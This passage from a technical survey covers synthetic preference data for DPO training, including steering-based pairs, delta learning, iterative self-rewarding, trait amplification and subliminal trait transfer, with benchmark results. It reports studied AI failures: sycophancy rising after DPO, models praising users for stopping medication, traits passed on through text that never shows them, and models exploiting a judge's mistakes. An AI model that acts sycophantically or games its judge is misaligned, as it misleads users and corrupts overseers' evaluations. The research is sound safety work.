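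| Test | 8B, start | 8B, HelpSteer3 | 8B, CAPS | 14B, start | 14B, HelpSteer3 | 14B, CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict) | 82.3 | 84.5 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
| IFBench (strict) | 25.7 | 32.3 | 35.0 | 27.7 | 34.7 | 38.3 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 | 63.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 79.7 |
| HealthBench | 41.5 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 47.6 | 47.9 |
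| PLawBench | 41.3 | 44.9 | 47.9 | 46.3 | 49.4 | 51.3 |
| MSLR | 55.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 47.7 | 65.8 |

CAPS scored higher in all 14 comparisons, but among the general tests its lead is large only in creative writing. On the other three, it leads by 1.3 to 3.7 points, based on one training run each. IFBench, like IFEval, checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. Its scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests it has 300 prompts, so the 8B model's lead there would be eight prompts.

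The medical scores are nearly equal, though CAPS used far fewer pairs. Wang and colleagues estimate that the medical pipeline made 5.4 million judge calls and cost $1,600 to $1,900, or 80 to 95 cents for each pair it kept. That is about three times the crowdworker rate in Klu's list, although crowdworkers couldn't reliably judge most medical answers.

In law, CAPS improved both models on both tests, while HelpSteer3 lowered the MSLR scores by more than 10 points. Because HelpSteer3 is a general dataset, this result shows the value of relevant data but not that synthetic labels are better than a lawyer's.

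The comparison also leaves the source of CAPS's advantage unclear. Wang and colleagues extracted the general criteria from HelpSteer3's own labelled pairs, so the synthetic data drew on the same human judgements it was compared against. It also used new queries and answers from different models, some much larger than the models being trained. Better answers could have made better DPO pairs, although simple imitation of the larger models doesn't explain the gains. Fine-tuning the 8B model on their answers to HelpSteer3's queries slightly lowered its IFBench score.

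Filtering may account for much of CAPS's lead over HelpSteer3. On IFBench, the 8B model's score fell from 35.0 to 33.0 without the ranking, to 31.3 without the attribution ratio at all, and to 28.7 without the query filter as well. The last two scores are below the 32.3 from HelpSteer3's human-labelled pairs, which had not gone through these filters. Nobody has tried CAPS's filters on those pairs or asked people to label CAPS's answers.

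With equal numbers of pairs, the 8B model scored almost the same on IFBench, 32.0 with 10,000 CAPS pairs and 31.3 with 10,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, a gap of two prompts. CAPS needed criteria from only 5,000 human-labelled pairs, so it may be a good way to get more from a small human dataset.

None of this tests steering directly, because CAPS samples ordinary answers. A developer could instead steer the model by telling it to meet the criterion in one answer and ignore it in the other, then use the same two scores to screen the pairs.

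### What steering adds when there is an unsteered control

Vitenko's experiment on shortening mathematical reasoning tests steering by comparing student models trained on steered and unsteered answers from the same model. On Qwen3 8B, DPO cut token use by less than a tenth with or without steering, while ordinary fine-tuning on steered answers cut it by a third.

The two sets of pairs differed mainly in their chosen answers. Of the 2,477 pairs in each set, 2,342 contrasted a short correct answer with an unsteered correct answer at least 1.5 times as long. Another 89 contrasted a correct answer with a wrong one. The last 46 were meant to discourage the model from stopping too early, so their rejected answers were wrong and no longer than the chosen ones.

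The gap between fine-tuning and DPO is hard to interpret. Fine-tuning used 6,268 answers and a learning rate 20 times as high as DPO's. Vitenko chose both learning rates by the loss on held-out unsteered data, and the rates chosen this way may not be the ones that shorten answers most. Each student was trained with only one seed.

His earlier tests on Qwen3 1.7B allow a broader comparison because they include a system prompt that asks the model to be concise. The table gives results on the same 500 mathematics questions, each relative to the untrained model. All students used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

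| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for concision | 23.9% | −1.75 (−3.05 to −0.45) |
| Steering left on at run time | 31.3% | −3.05 (−4.40 to −1.70) |
| Fine-tuning, unsteered answers | 0.2% | −0.7 (−1.9 to 0.5) |
| Fine-tuning, steered answers | 32.8% | −2.3 (−3.6 to −1.1) |
| DPO, unsteered pairs | 23.8% | −1.5 (−2.6 to −0.2) |
| DPO, steered pairs | 18.9% | +0.8 (−0.4 to 1.9) |

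The prompt saved as many tokens as DPO on unsteered pairs, with a similar loss of accuracy, and required no training. DPO on steered pairs saved fewer tokens but showed no loss of accuracy. The 8B model did not show this advantage, as its accuracy fell by 0.40 points with steered pairs and 0.12 with unsteered ones.

Prompting also did well in a study of emotional tone. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 8B an instruction and a few examples, and its open-ended answers then showed the intended emotion 87.3% of the time. The best steering vector that kept the text fluent reached 74.6%, fine-tuning 73.5% and DPO 57.8%. The DPO model was trained for 128 steps and the fine-tuned model for 2,048, on different data, so their scores are weak evidence of which of those two methods is better.

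In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' verdicts more than DPO or steering did. They tried to make three models place less weight on a chosen value, such as security, by fine-tuning on numerical survey ratings, DPO on opposing statements, or steering with vectors from those statements. They measured how far each model's verdicts on everyday disputes moved in the expected direction. Fine-tuning moved them by 5.1 to 18.5 points, DPO by −3.6 to 1.1, and steering by −0.8 to 1.2. The methods used the same survey statements in different formats, which may have mattered as much as the training method.

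### Leaving the steering on at run time

A developer who has a good steering vector could skip generating preference pairs and apply the vector at inference instead. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the developer can adjust the strength or turn the steering off.

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, made such a vector from 100 preference pairs. Their method, PALRS, averages the difference between the activations for chosen and rejected answers, then adds the result at one layer. On a reduced version of GSM8K, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 72% to 82%. On all five models tested, PALRS scored 2.6% to 20.5% higher, in relative terms, than DPO trained on the same 100 pairs.

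The DPO side of this comparison was weak. DPO made three passes over 100 pairs with at least eight pairs per step, which is at most about 38 training steps, compared with about 766 for ICON². Its settings were also fixed, whereas La Cava and Tagarelli searched for the best sample of pairs, token position, layer and strength for each model and task. They describe no separate validation questions for this search, so part of the lead may come from picking the best of many attempts.

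DSPA (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) adapts the steering to the prompt. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. DSPA estimates from preference pairs which features are more common in rejected answers to each kind of prompt, then weakens those features as the model writes. The table gives MT-Bench scores with about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs and with 250.

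| Model | Start | DSPA, all pairs | DPO, all pairs | DSPA, 250 pairs | DPO, 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.36 | 3.95 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.39 | 5.02 | 5.05 | 4.82 | 4.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.12 | 4.86 | 5.52 | 4.69 | 4.34 |

With 250 pairs, DSPA did better than DPO on all three models, though only slightly on the smallest. With all the pairs, the two methods tied on the Gemma models, and DPO did clearly better on Qwen. More tuning may improve DPO's results on Gemma, because Wedgwood and colleagues tuned it only lightly and it lowered both Gemma models' AlpacaEval scores below their starting points.

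Preparing DSPA also takes much less compute. DPO on Qwen took nearly 12 hours on four processors, and DSPA took about a fifteenth of that time on one. That is roughly 48 processor-hours for DPO and less than one for DSPA. These figures exclude training the autoencoders, which exist for only some model families.

Both studies used existing pairs, so they don't show whether a vector works better at run time or as a source of training data. Vitenko's 8B experiment compares these two uses on one narrow task. On 1,000 questions, accuracy fell by 0.02 points with steering left on and by 0.85 points after fine-tuning on the steered answers. On 400 harder questions, the drops were 0.31 and 1.44 points. Fine-tuning removed the need to steer at run time but lowered accuracy somewhat, though part of that loss may have come from training on the shortest answers.

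### Using a smaller model to write the rejected answer

Two models of different sizes can also produce a preference pair. The larger one writes the chosen answer and the smaller one the rejected answer, with no vector, special prompt or judge. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that such a pair can improve a model even if neither answer is as good as the model's own, because the model learns from the difference, or delta, between them.

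They demonstrated this with a feature they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B normally averaged 5.9 per answer, and they trained it on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
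| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning made the model imitate the examples, so it wrote fewer headings. DPO trained it to favour more headings, and it ended up making nearly every word a heading. This kind of extrapolation lets weak pairs improve a strong model, but it can also turn a slight, unintended difference within the pairs into a serious fault.

The gain in real quality was small. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model on 50,000 prompts, and the 8B model's average over eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning the original 8B model on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it with the preference labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2.

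Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on Tülu 3, an open 8B model. Its original preference data used answers from models as large as 72B and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. They kept the starting model and prompts but paired answers from 3B and 1.5B Qwen models. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average score over 11 tests, and generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

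In their analysis, the chosen answers only had to be about as good as the starting model's. Beyond that, the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers mattered most. Pan and colleagues, however, found that improving the chosen answers helped much more than widening the gap. Their evidence came from AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole answers, whereas the 11 tests include mathematics and factual knowledge. A developer who cares mainly about chat quality should therefore be cautious about weak chosen answers.

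The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning to train its open Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the reasoning model on the chosen answers lowered its score on every test, while DPO on the pairs improved it. The DPO model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

As a side effect, delta learning can make models more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to wrong ones. For the 7B Olmo 3 chat model, DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. About half of the 260,000 DPO pairs came from delta learning, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. Training on only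 those pairs gave a rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed gave 0.6%.

The larger Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and DPO passed that difference on to the student. Across 15 students trained on data from different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the students gave in. The preference pairs themselves looked harmless, since only 11 conversations included a factual correction by the user and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspect preference pairs had little effect, so screening them individually isn't a reliable way to catch this kind of problem.

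With steering, one model writes both answers, so they can't differ because they came from different models. But a vector for helpfulness might also make the model more agreeable. Before generating the data, a developer can check for this by running the same objection test on the model under each steering condition. If the model gives in 24% of the time under the good condition and 8% under the bad one, the ratio is 3, and DPO may carry that difference into the finished model. Blank and colleagues didn't test steered pairs, so the developer also needs to run the test on the finished model.

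### How to run a fair comparison

To test whether steered pairs can replace human labels, a developer should vary the answers and the labels separately. For each of 10,000 prompts, the developer generates two steered answers and two ordinary ones, then labels both pairs in two ways.

| Answers | Automatic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | From the steering condition | People compare the same two answers |
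| Ordinary | From a judge model | People compare the same two answers |

Training with DPO on each of the four datasets gives four models. Models in the same row are trained on identical answers, so comparing them shows the effect of the labels. Comparing the two models trained on human labels shows the effect of the answers. Labellers should have to pick a winner even when the answers seem equal, so that every dataset keeps 10,000 pairs.

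At the crowdworker rate in Klu's list, 20,000 comparisons would cost about $6,000. Single crowdworkers often disagree with the majority, so three people should label a sample of about 500 pairs from each set. If the three often disagree, automatic labels may do better only because the human labellers were careless.

The simpler alternatives should use the same prompts. They include fine-tuning on the steered chosen answers, DPO with a smaller model's answers as the rejected ones, and the original model with the good prompt or steering vector still applied.

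A fair comparison uses the same loss and the same amount of tuning for every dataset. For example, the developer could try three learning rates and two values of β on each, choose the best combination on validation prompts, and repeat that run with three seeds. Reusing settings that suited one dataset would favour that dataset, as may have happened in the comparison of SSO with UltraFeedback.

A comparison can't always give both methods the same number of pairs and the same amount of computation. Making a pair by ranking five answers requires 2.5 times as many generated answers as making one by steering two. The developer can therefore run one comparison with equal numbers of pairs and another with equal computation, including that used for vectors, filters, judge calls and tuning. By the figures reported for ICON², which leave out much of its filtering, the computation needed for 100,000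 ranked pairs would produce about 180,000 steered ones.

For the final test, a judge that played no part in making the data should compare the models' answers to new prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Reducing that to 2 points takes about 2,400 prompts. People should judge at least 400 of the comparisons, which gives a margin of about 5 points. The models should also take the safety, length and objection tests, because a model can win on general quality while getting worse on any of them.

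If the prompt alone or ordinary fine-tuning performs within the margin of error of DPO on steered pairs, the developer should use the simpler method. If training on steered answers works equally well with and without human labels, the labels aren't worth buying.

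## Repeating the process on the model's own data

Preference pairs become outdated as the policy model changes, so a developer can generate new ones for each round of training. In each round, the latest model answers a set of prompts, steering or a judge determines the labels, and DPO on the new pairs produces the next model.

The developer also has to decide where each round of training starts. One option is to keep training the latest checkpoint, as self-rewarding training usually does. Another is to restart from the original model each round and use the latest checkpoint only to generate data, as SynPO does.

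When each round continues from the latest checkpoint, that checkpoint normally becomes the new reference model, so DPO only limits how far the model moves within one round. Suppose each round widens the log-probability gap between two kinds of answer by 5, which is a margin of 0.5 at β = 0.1. After six rounds, the gap has widened by 30 and the odds of the favoured kind have risen about ten-trillion-fold, though the margin never exceeded 0.5 in any round. If the developer instead restarts from the original model each round and trains for the same number of steps, the sixth model may have moved no further than the first.

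### When the two answers become too alike

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3.1 8B through four rounds of self-rewarding training. GPT-4o-mini scored the chosen and rejected answers, and the gap between their scores shrank by a factor of nine. The model's last-layer activations for the two answers also became more similar. As a model improves, it writes fewer bad answers, so its worst sample gets closer in quality to its best.

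This can shrink the DPO gradient ∇L, because it depends on the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, multiplied by β and the pair's weight σ(−m).

Write h⁺ and h⁻ for the model's internal representations of the two answers, and g(h) for the gradient of an answer's log-probability. If g changes smoothly with h, there is a constant C such that

|g(h⁺) − g(h⁻)| ≤ C |h⁺ − h⁻|

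and because σ(−m) is always below 1,

|∇L| ≤ βC |h⁺ − h⁻|

As the representations converge, the two answers' gradients increasingly cancel, so the overall gradient approaches zero. This can happen while σ(−m) is still 0.5, whereas a wide margin shrinks the gradient by shrinking σ(−m).

The proof treats text as if it varied continuously, and it gives no value for C. A smaller gradient may not slow training, because optimisers such as Adam rescale it before each step. Noise is probably the bigger practical problem, because the judge mislabels more pairs when two answers are almost equally good, and rescaling enlarges these errors along with the signal.

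Wang and colleagues kept the answers apart by taking them from different versions of the model. One round of their method works like this:

1. The latest model and the initial model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the latest model scores all 14.
2. The latest model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one, and it often comes from the initial model.
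3. A copy of the latest model trains on these pairs with DPO. This temporary model stands in for a future version.
4. The temporary model writes seven more answers. If the best of them scores higher than the chosen answer, it replaces it.
5. The latest model trains on the improved pairs, and the developer discards the temporary one.

Each round of this method involves two training runs, so two rounds are compared with four ordinary ones. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge instead of the default. The model started at 8.73.

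| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| Older rejected answers only | 14.35 | 20.96 | 24.75 | 25.73 |
| Full method | 20.48 | 27.94 | – | – |

Most of the improvement came from the older rejected answers. In round 1 the latest model is still the initial model, so using older rejected answers only adds more samples to choose from, and the first two rows are close. The lead appears in round 2, once the two models differ. After the final round, older rejected answers account for 5.8 points of the full method's 8-point lead. They account for nearly all of the lead in raw win rate, which is 19.69 for the baseline, 29.06 with older rejected answers and 29.44 with the full method. A developer can therefore leave out the temporary model at first.

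The benefit varied between models. The full method raised the best length-controlled score from 21.5 to 34.0 on Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 35.6 to 38.7 on Llama 3.1 70B, and it made almost no difference on a 3B model. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.3% with the full method and 55.0% with ordinary self-rewarding. Ordinary self-rewarding was still improving in its fourth round, so the fading gradient had not stopped it from learning.

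Old rejected answers may also stop being useful after many rounds, because they are no longer on-policy for the latest model. The developer can repeat the log-probability check each round and switch to a more recent source when the old answers fail it.

### When a trait grows with each round

Taking rejected answers from an old model creates another risk. If the latest model flatters users more than the original did, the chosen answers will tend to be more flattering than the rejected ones, and DPO will reward flattery even if nobody intended it. The same applies to length. In the experiment above, the average answer grew from 1,324 characters to 2,063 with the full method, compared with 1,882 after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

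*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether traits grow when models train on their own output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The paper studies seven traits: a mystical tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment seeded with risky financial advice.

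The experiment began with a seed model for each trait, trained on a small set of examples. Each model then generated the training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini rated each model's answers to 12 questions per trait, giving separate scores from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score rose at least 15 points above the seed model's in round 4 or later.

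With supervised fine-tuning, where each round normally restarted from the initial model, traits mostly stayed level or faded. The lucky trait grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each round had 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by round 6. With 250 or 1,000 examples per round, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, in some runs for 20 rounds. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification.

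The few cases of growth were also hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning set-ups that had amplified the trait, using new random seeds. The trait grew in 43 of 170 runs when they reused the original seed model, but in only one of 170 when they retrained the seed model too.

Growth usually came with a loss of coherence. One lucky model ended up writing little except emojis, and hopeless models kept repeating "I'm sorry". Sycophancy was a worrying exception, because some sycophantic models still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

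DPO gave different results. Roe and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on 100 seed pairs, then on 40 to 160 new pairs per round. The latest model wrote the chosen answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones, much as in Temporal Self-Rewarding but without a judge. When training continued from the latest checkpoint, the lucky and bliss traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. They didn't test sycophancy with DPO.

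Coherence scores mostly stayed high, so continued DPO partly avoided the trade-off that limited growth in fine-tuning. There were still signs of damage. Sentences were much shorter by round 4, and combining a low β with more pairs made some models incoherent. Taking the rejected answers from the model two rounds back, instead of from the initial model, didn't prevent the growth.

Restarting from the initial model almost eliminated the trait's growth. The trait grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each round, and even then it stopped growing after round 2. Continued fine-tuning on documents produced no growth, so continued training alone wasn't enough to cause it. Growth is a concern when training continues on pairs in which the chosen answers show more of the trait than the rejected ones.

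A short calculation suggests why restarting worked, and when it might not. Let k be the amount by which training has so far raised the log-odds of a superstitious answer over a plain one. In Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO that minimises its loss perfectly, the next round changes k to

k/β if training restarts, or k + k/β if it continues

With k = 1 and β = 0.1, that is 10 or 11, so restarting should hardly help. But these runs were far from perfect minimisation, because a round had only 160 pairs and, at two pairs per step, 80 steps. Restarting keeps the effects of those steps from accumulating over the rounds. A developer with 60,000 pairs per round trains for much longer, so restarting may give less protection, though no one has tested that.

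### What the theoretical guarantee covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, the study that uses the model's own log-probability as the reward instead of a written judgement, seems more reassuring about continued training. It proves that the influence of a poor starting model can fade exponentially over the rounds. Training continues from the latest model, which also serves as the reference, and the loss is a squared-error relative of DPO's. The proof assumes that:

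- the training can represent the ideal solution to each round;
- in every round, the model gives its most probable answer to each prompt a probability of at least c;
- that answer's log-probability is at least γ above the runner-up's;
- β is no larger than about 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs per round. For 10,000 pairs that is roughly 0.01, a tenth of a common setting.

Write T for the number of rounds and κ for the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting model's probability for its top answer. The chance that the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is then at most about

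[1 / (γδ√n)] · [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Only the last term depends on the starting model, and it shrinks with each round.

For long answers, however, c is tiny. If the top answer has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even with γδ = 1, the bound would fall below 1 only with more than a billion pairs per round, and a probability bound above 1 is uninformative. With 10,000 pairs, the starting model's term would shrink by only about 0.1% per round. The result is more informative for very short answers, such as a single number.

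The theorem also concerns the model's confidence in its answer, not whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a 60% chance and "Canberra" 40% when a user asks for Australia's capital. If log-probability is the reward and β is 0.1, one perfect update raises the odds of 1.5 to the 11th power, which gives "Sydney" a 98.9% chance. This counts as progress under the theorem. The log-odds have grown by a factor of 11, as the lucky trait's did in the calculation for continued DPO. So the guarantee doesn't contradict the results on growing traits, and it doesn't protect against a bias the model already favours.

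### Traits that the text doesn't show

Reading the pairs can reveal a trait that appears in the answers, but some traits pass from one model to another through text that never mentions them, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the original 2025 experiments, a model instructed to love a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers, and another model fine-tuned on those numbers then named that animal as its favourite more often. Anthropic reported that this transfer was unreliable when the two models had different base models. In a self-training loop, the model that generates the data and the model trained on it share a base model, the condition where transfer is strongest.

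Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tested DPO on pairs much like those from opposing prompts. They had a 1B OLMo model answer 125,000 questions twice, once with a prompt telling it that it loved owls and once without, and used the answer given with the prompt as the chosen one. They then removed pairs that matched a list of owl-related patterns or in which a judge model detected any sign of owls.

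Training on a random 4,000 of the remaining pairs barely changed how often the model put owls in its stories, but a selected set of the same size usually had a clear effect. The selection score was the R that Liu and colleagues used to find reliable labels, with the owl prompt as the good prompt, no prompt in place of the bad one, and a correction for length. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced this kind of selection and used it to find subsets of ordinary preference data that pass on a trait. A developer who keeps only high-scoring pairs may therefore also concentrate any side effects of the good prompt.

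Holding the model closer to its reference isn't a reliable defence against trait transfer. On two existing preference datasets, Feng and colleagues found that raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the transfer, though raising it to 0.64 weakened it again. Traits also transferred more strongly with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) shows that preference labels alone can carry a trait. An unbiased Qwen2.5 7B model wrote five number sequences per prompt, and a second copy of the model scored each sequence by how much an instruction to love a certain animal raised that sequence's probability. The highest-scoring sequence became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer.

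The model trained on these pairs gave the target animal a higher probability than a model trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped on 96% of test questions for lions, 82% for cats and 52% for pandas. The difference between the two models shrank in a second round of DPO for all three animals. In early tests with a judge that stated its choice between two sequences in words, a prompt alone did not pass on the preference in the intended direction. Written verdicts may therefore pass on less of the preference than labels based on log-probabilities.

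Activation steering seems to pass on traits more strongly than prompting. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, added a steering vector to a model while it wrote number sequences, then fine-tuned an unsteered copy on those sequences. On all four models they tested, this transferred preferences better than a prompt did. The copy's activations moved along the steering vector, mostly around the layers where they had applied it. When they subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the copy generally moved the opposite way.

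Two other studies found that a model can learn a steering vector from text generated by a steered model, but their results differ for text from prompted models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing one direction from a prompted model's activations eliminated nearly all of the transfer. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), students learned the vector from steered models but not from prompted ones.

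This suggests that DPO on steered preference pairs might pass on the whole vector, including parts that don't show in the text. The chosen answer comes from adding the vector and the rejected one from subtracting it, so making the first more likely and the second less likely could both push the model in the vector's direction. If a helpfulness vector also contains some flattery, the trained model could become more flattering even if no answer in the dataset flatters anyone. The steering experiments used fine-tuning, mostly on numbers, and nobody has repeated them with DPO on steered pairs. Most of the traits were simple preferences that researchers had planted.

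Restarting doesn't fully solve this problem, because the affected model still writes the next round's data. Rewriting the answers may not solve it either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models instructed to love an animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. Training on the paraphrases raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1.

Better screening helps when the signal is only well disguised. Feng and colleagues examined a dataset designed to pass on a fondness for Catholicism, after a judge model had removed visible references to it. A different judge model rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". Training on a regenerated dataset screened by the new judge roughly halved the effect. SALVE, a method from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026),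 searches for a prompt that describes the trait hidden in a whole dataset, and it recovered such prompts from DPO data. Neither method can guarantee that a dataset is clean, so the developer also needs to test the trained model.

### When to stop, and what to keep fixed

Restarting is the safer default. SynPO kept improving over four rounds of restarts, so it needn't prevent gains in quality. The developer should write down a stopping rule before round 1, since it is tempting to try one more round after seeing a good score. A reasonable rule is to run at most three rounds, and to start another only if all of these conditions hold:

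- The new model wins more than 53.5% of comparisons with the best earlier model on about 800 prompts. A smaller lead is within the margin of error.
- No unwanted trait has risen more than five percentage points above its level in the original model. The tests should cover at least flattery, giving in to objections and needless refusals. Comparing with the previous round isn't enough, because a rise of three points per round adds up to 15 over five rounds.
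- Answers haven't become much longer or more repetitive, and sentences haven't become much shorter. Coherence scores can miss these changes.
- The judge confirms about as many labels as in round 1, and the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers is at least half as large.

These thresholds are starting points that no study has tested. If only the last condition fails, the developer can try rejected answers from an earlier model. If a trait has grown, they should discard the round and find out whether the chosen answers, the labels or the steering introduced it. If the win rate hasn't improved, they should stop and keep the earlier model. In the ordinary self-rewarding run on Llama 3.1 8B, the first two rounds gave about three quarters of the total gain, so stopping early may sacrifice little improvement.

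The developer needs to keep an untouched copy of the original model throughout, to restart from and to compare against. The judge should be a frozen copy too, or a rise in scores may only mean that the judge has become more lenient. The criteria and the method for extracting steering vectors should also stay fixed, but the developer needs to extract new vectors from each model that writes pairs and check their sign and strength again.

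Each round should use new training prompts, so that the model doesn't keep training on the same questions, but the test prompts should stay the same. The developer should save a separate test set for the final model, because picking the best of several checkpoints on the same prompts inflates its score. A few hundred human-labelled pairs are also worth reusing in every round. If the judge matches their labels less often in round 3 than in round 1, something in the judging set-up has changed. If its agreement with people falls only on newly written answers, the model has probably learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.
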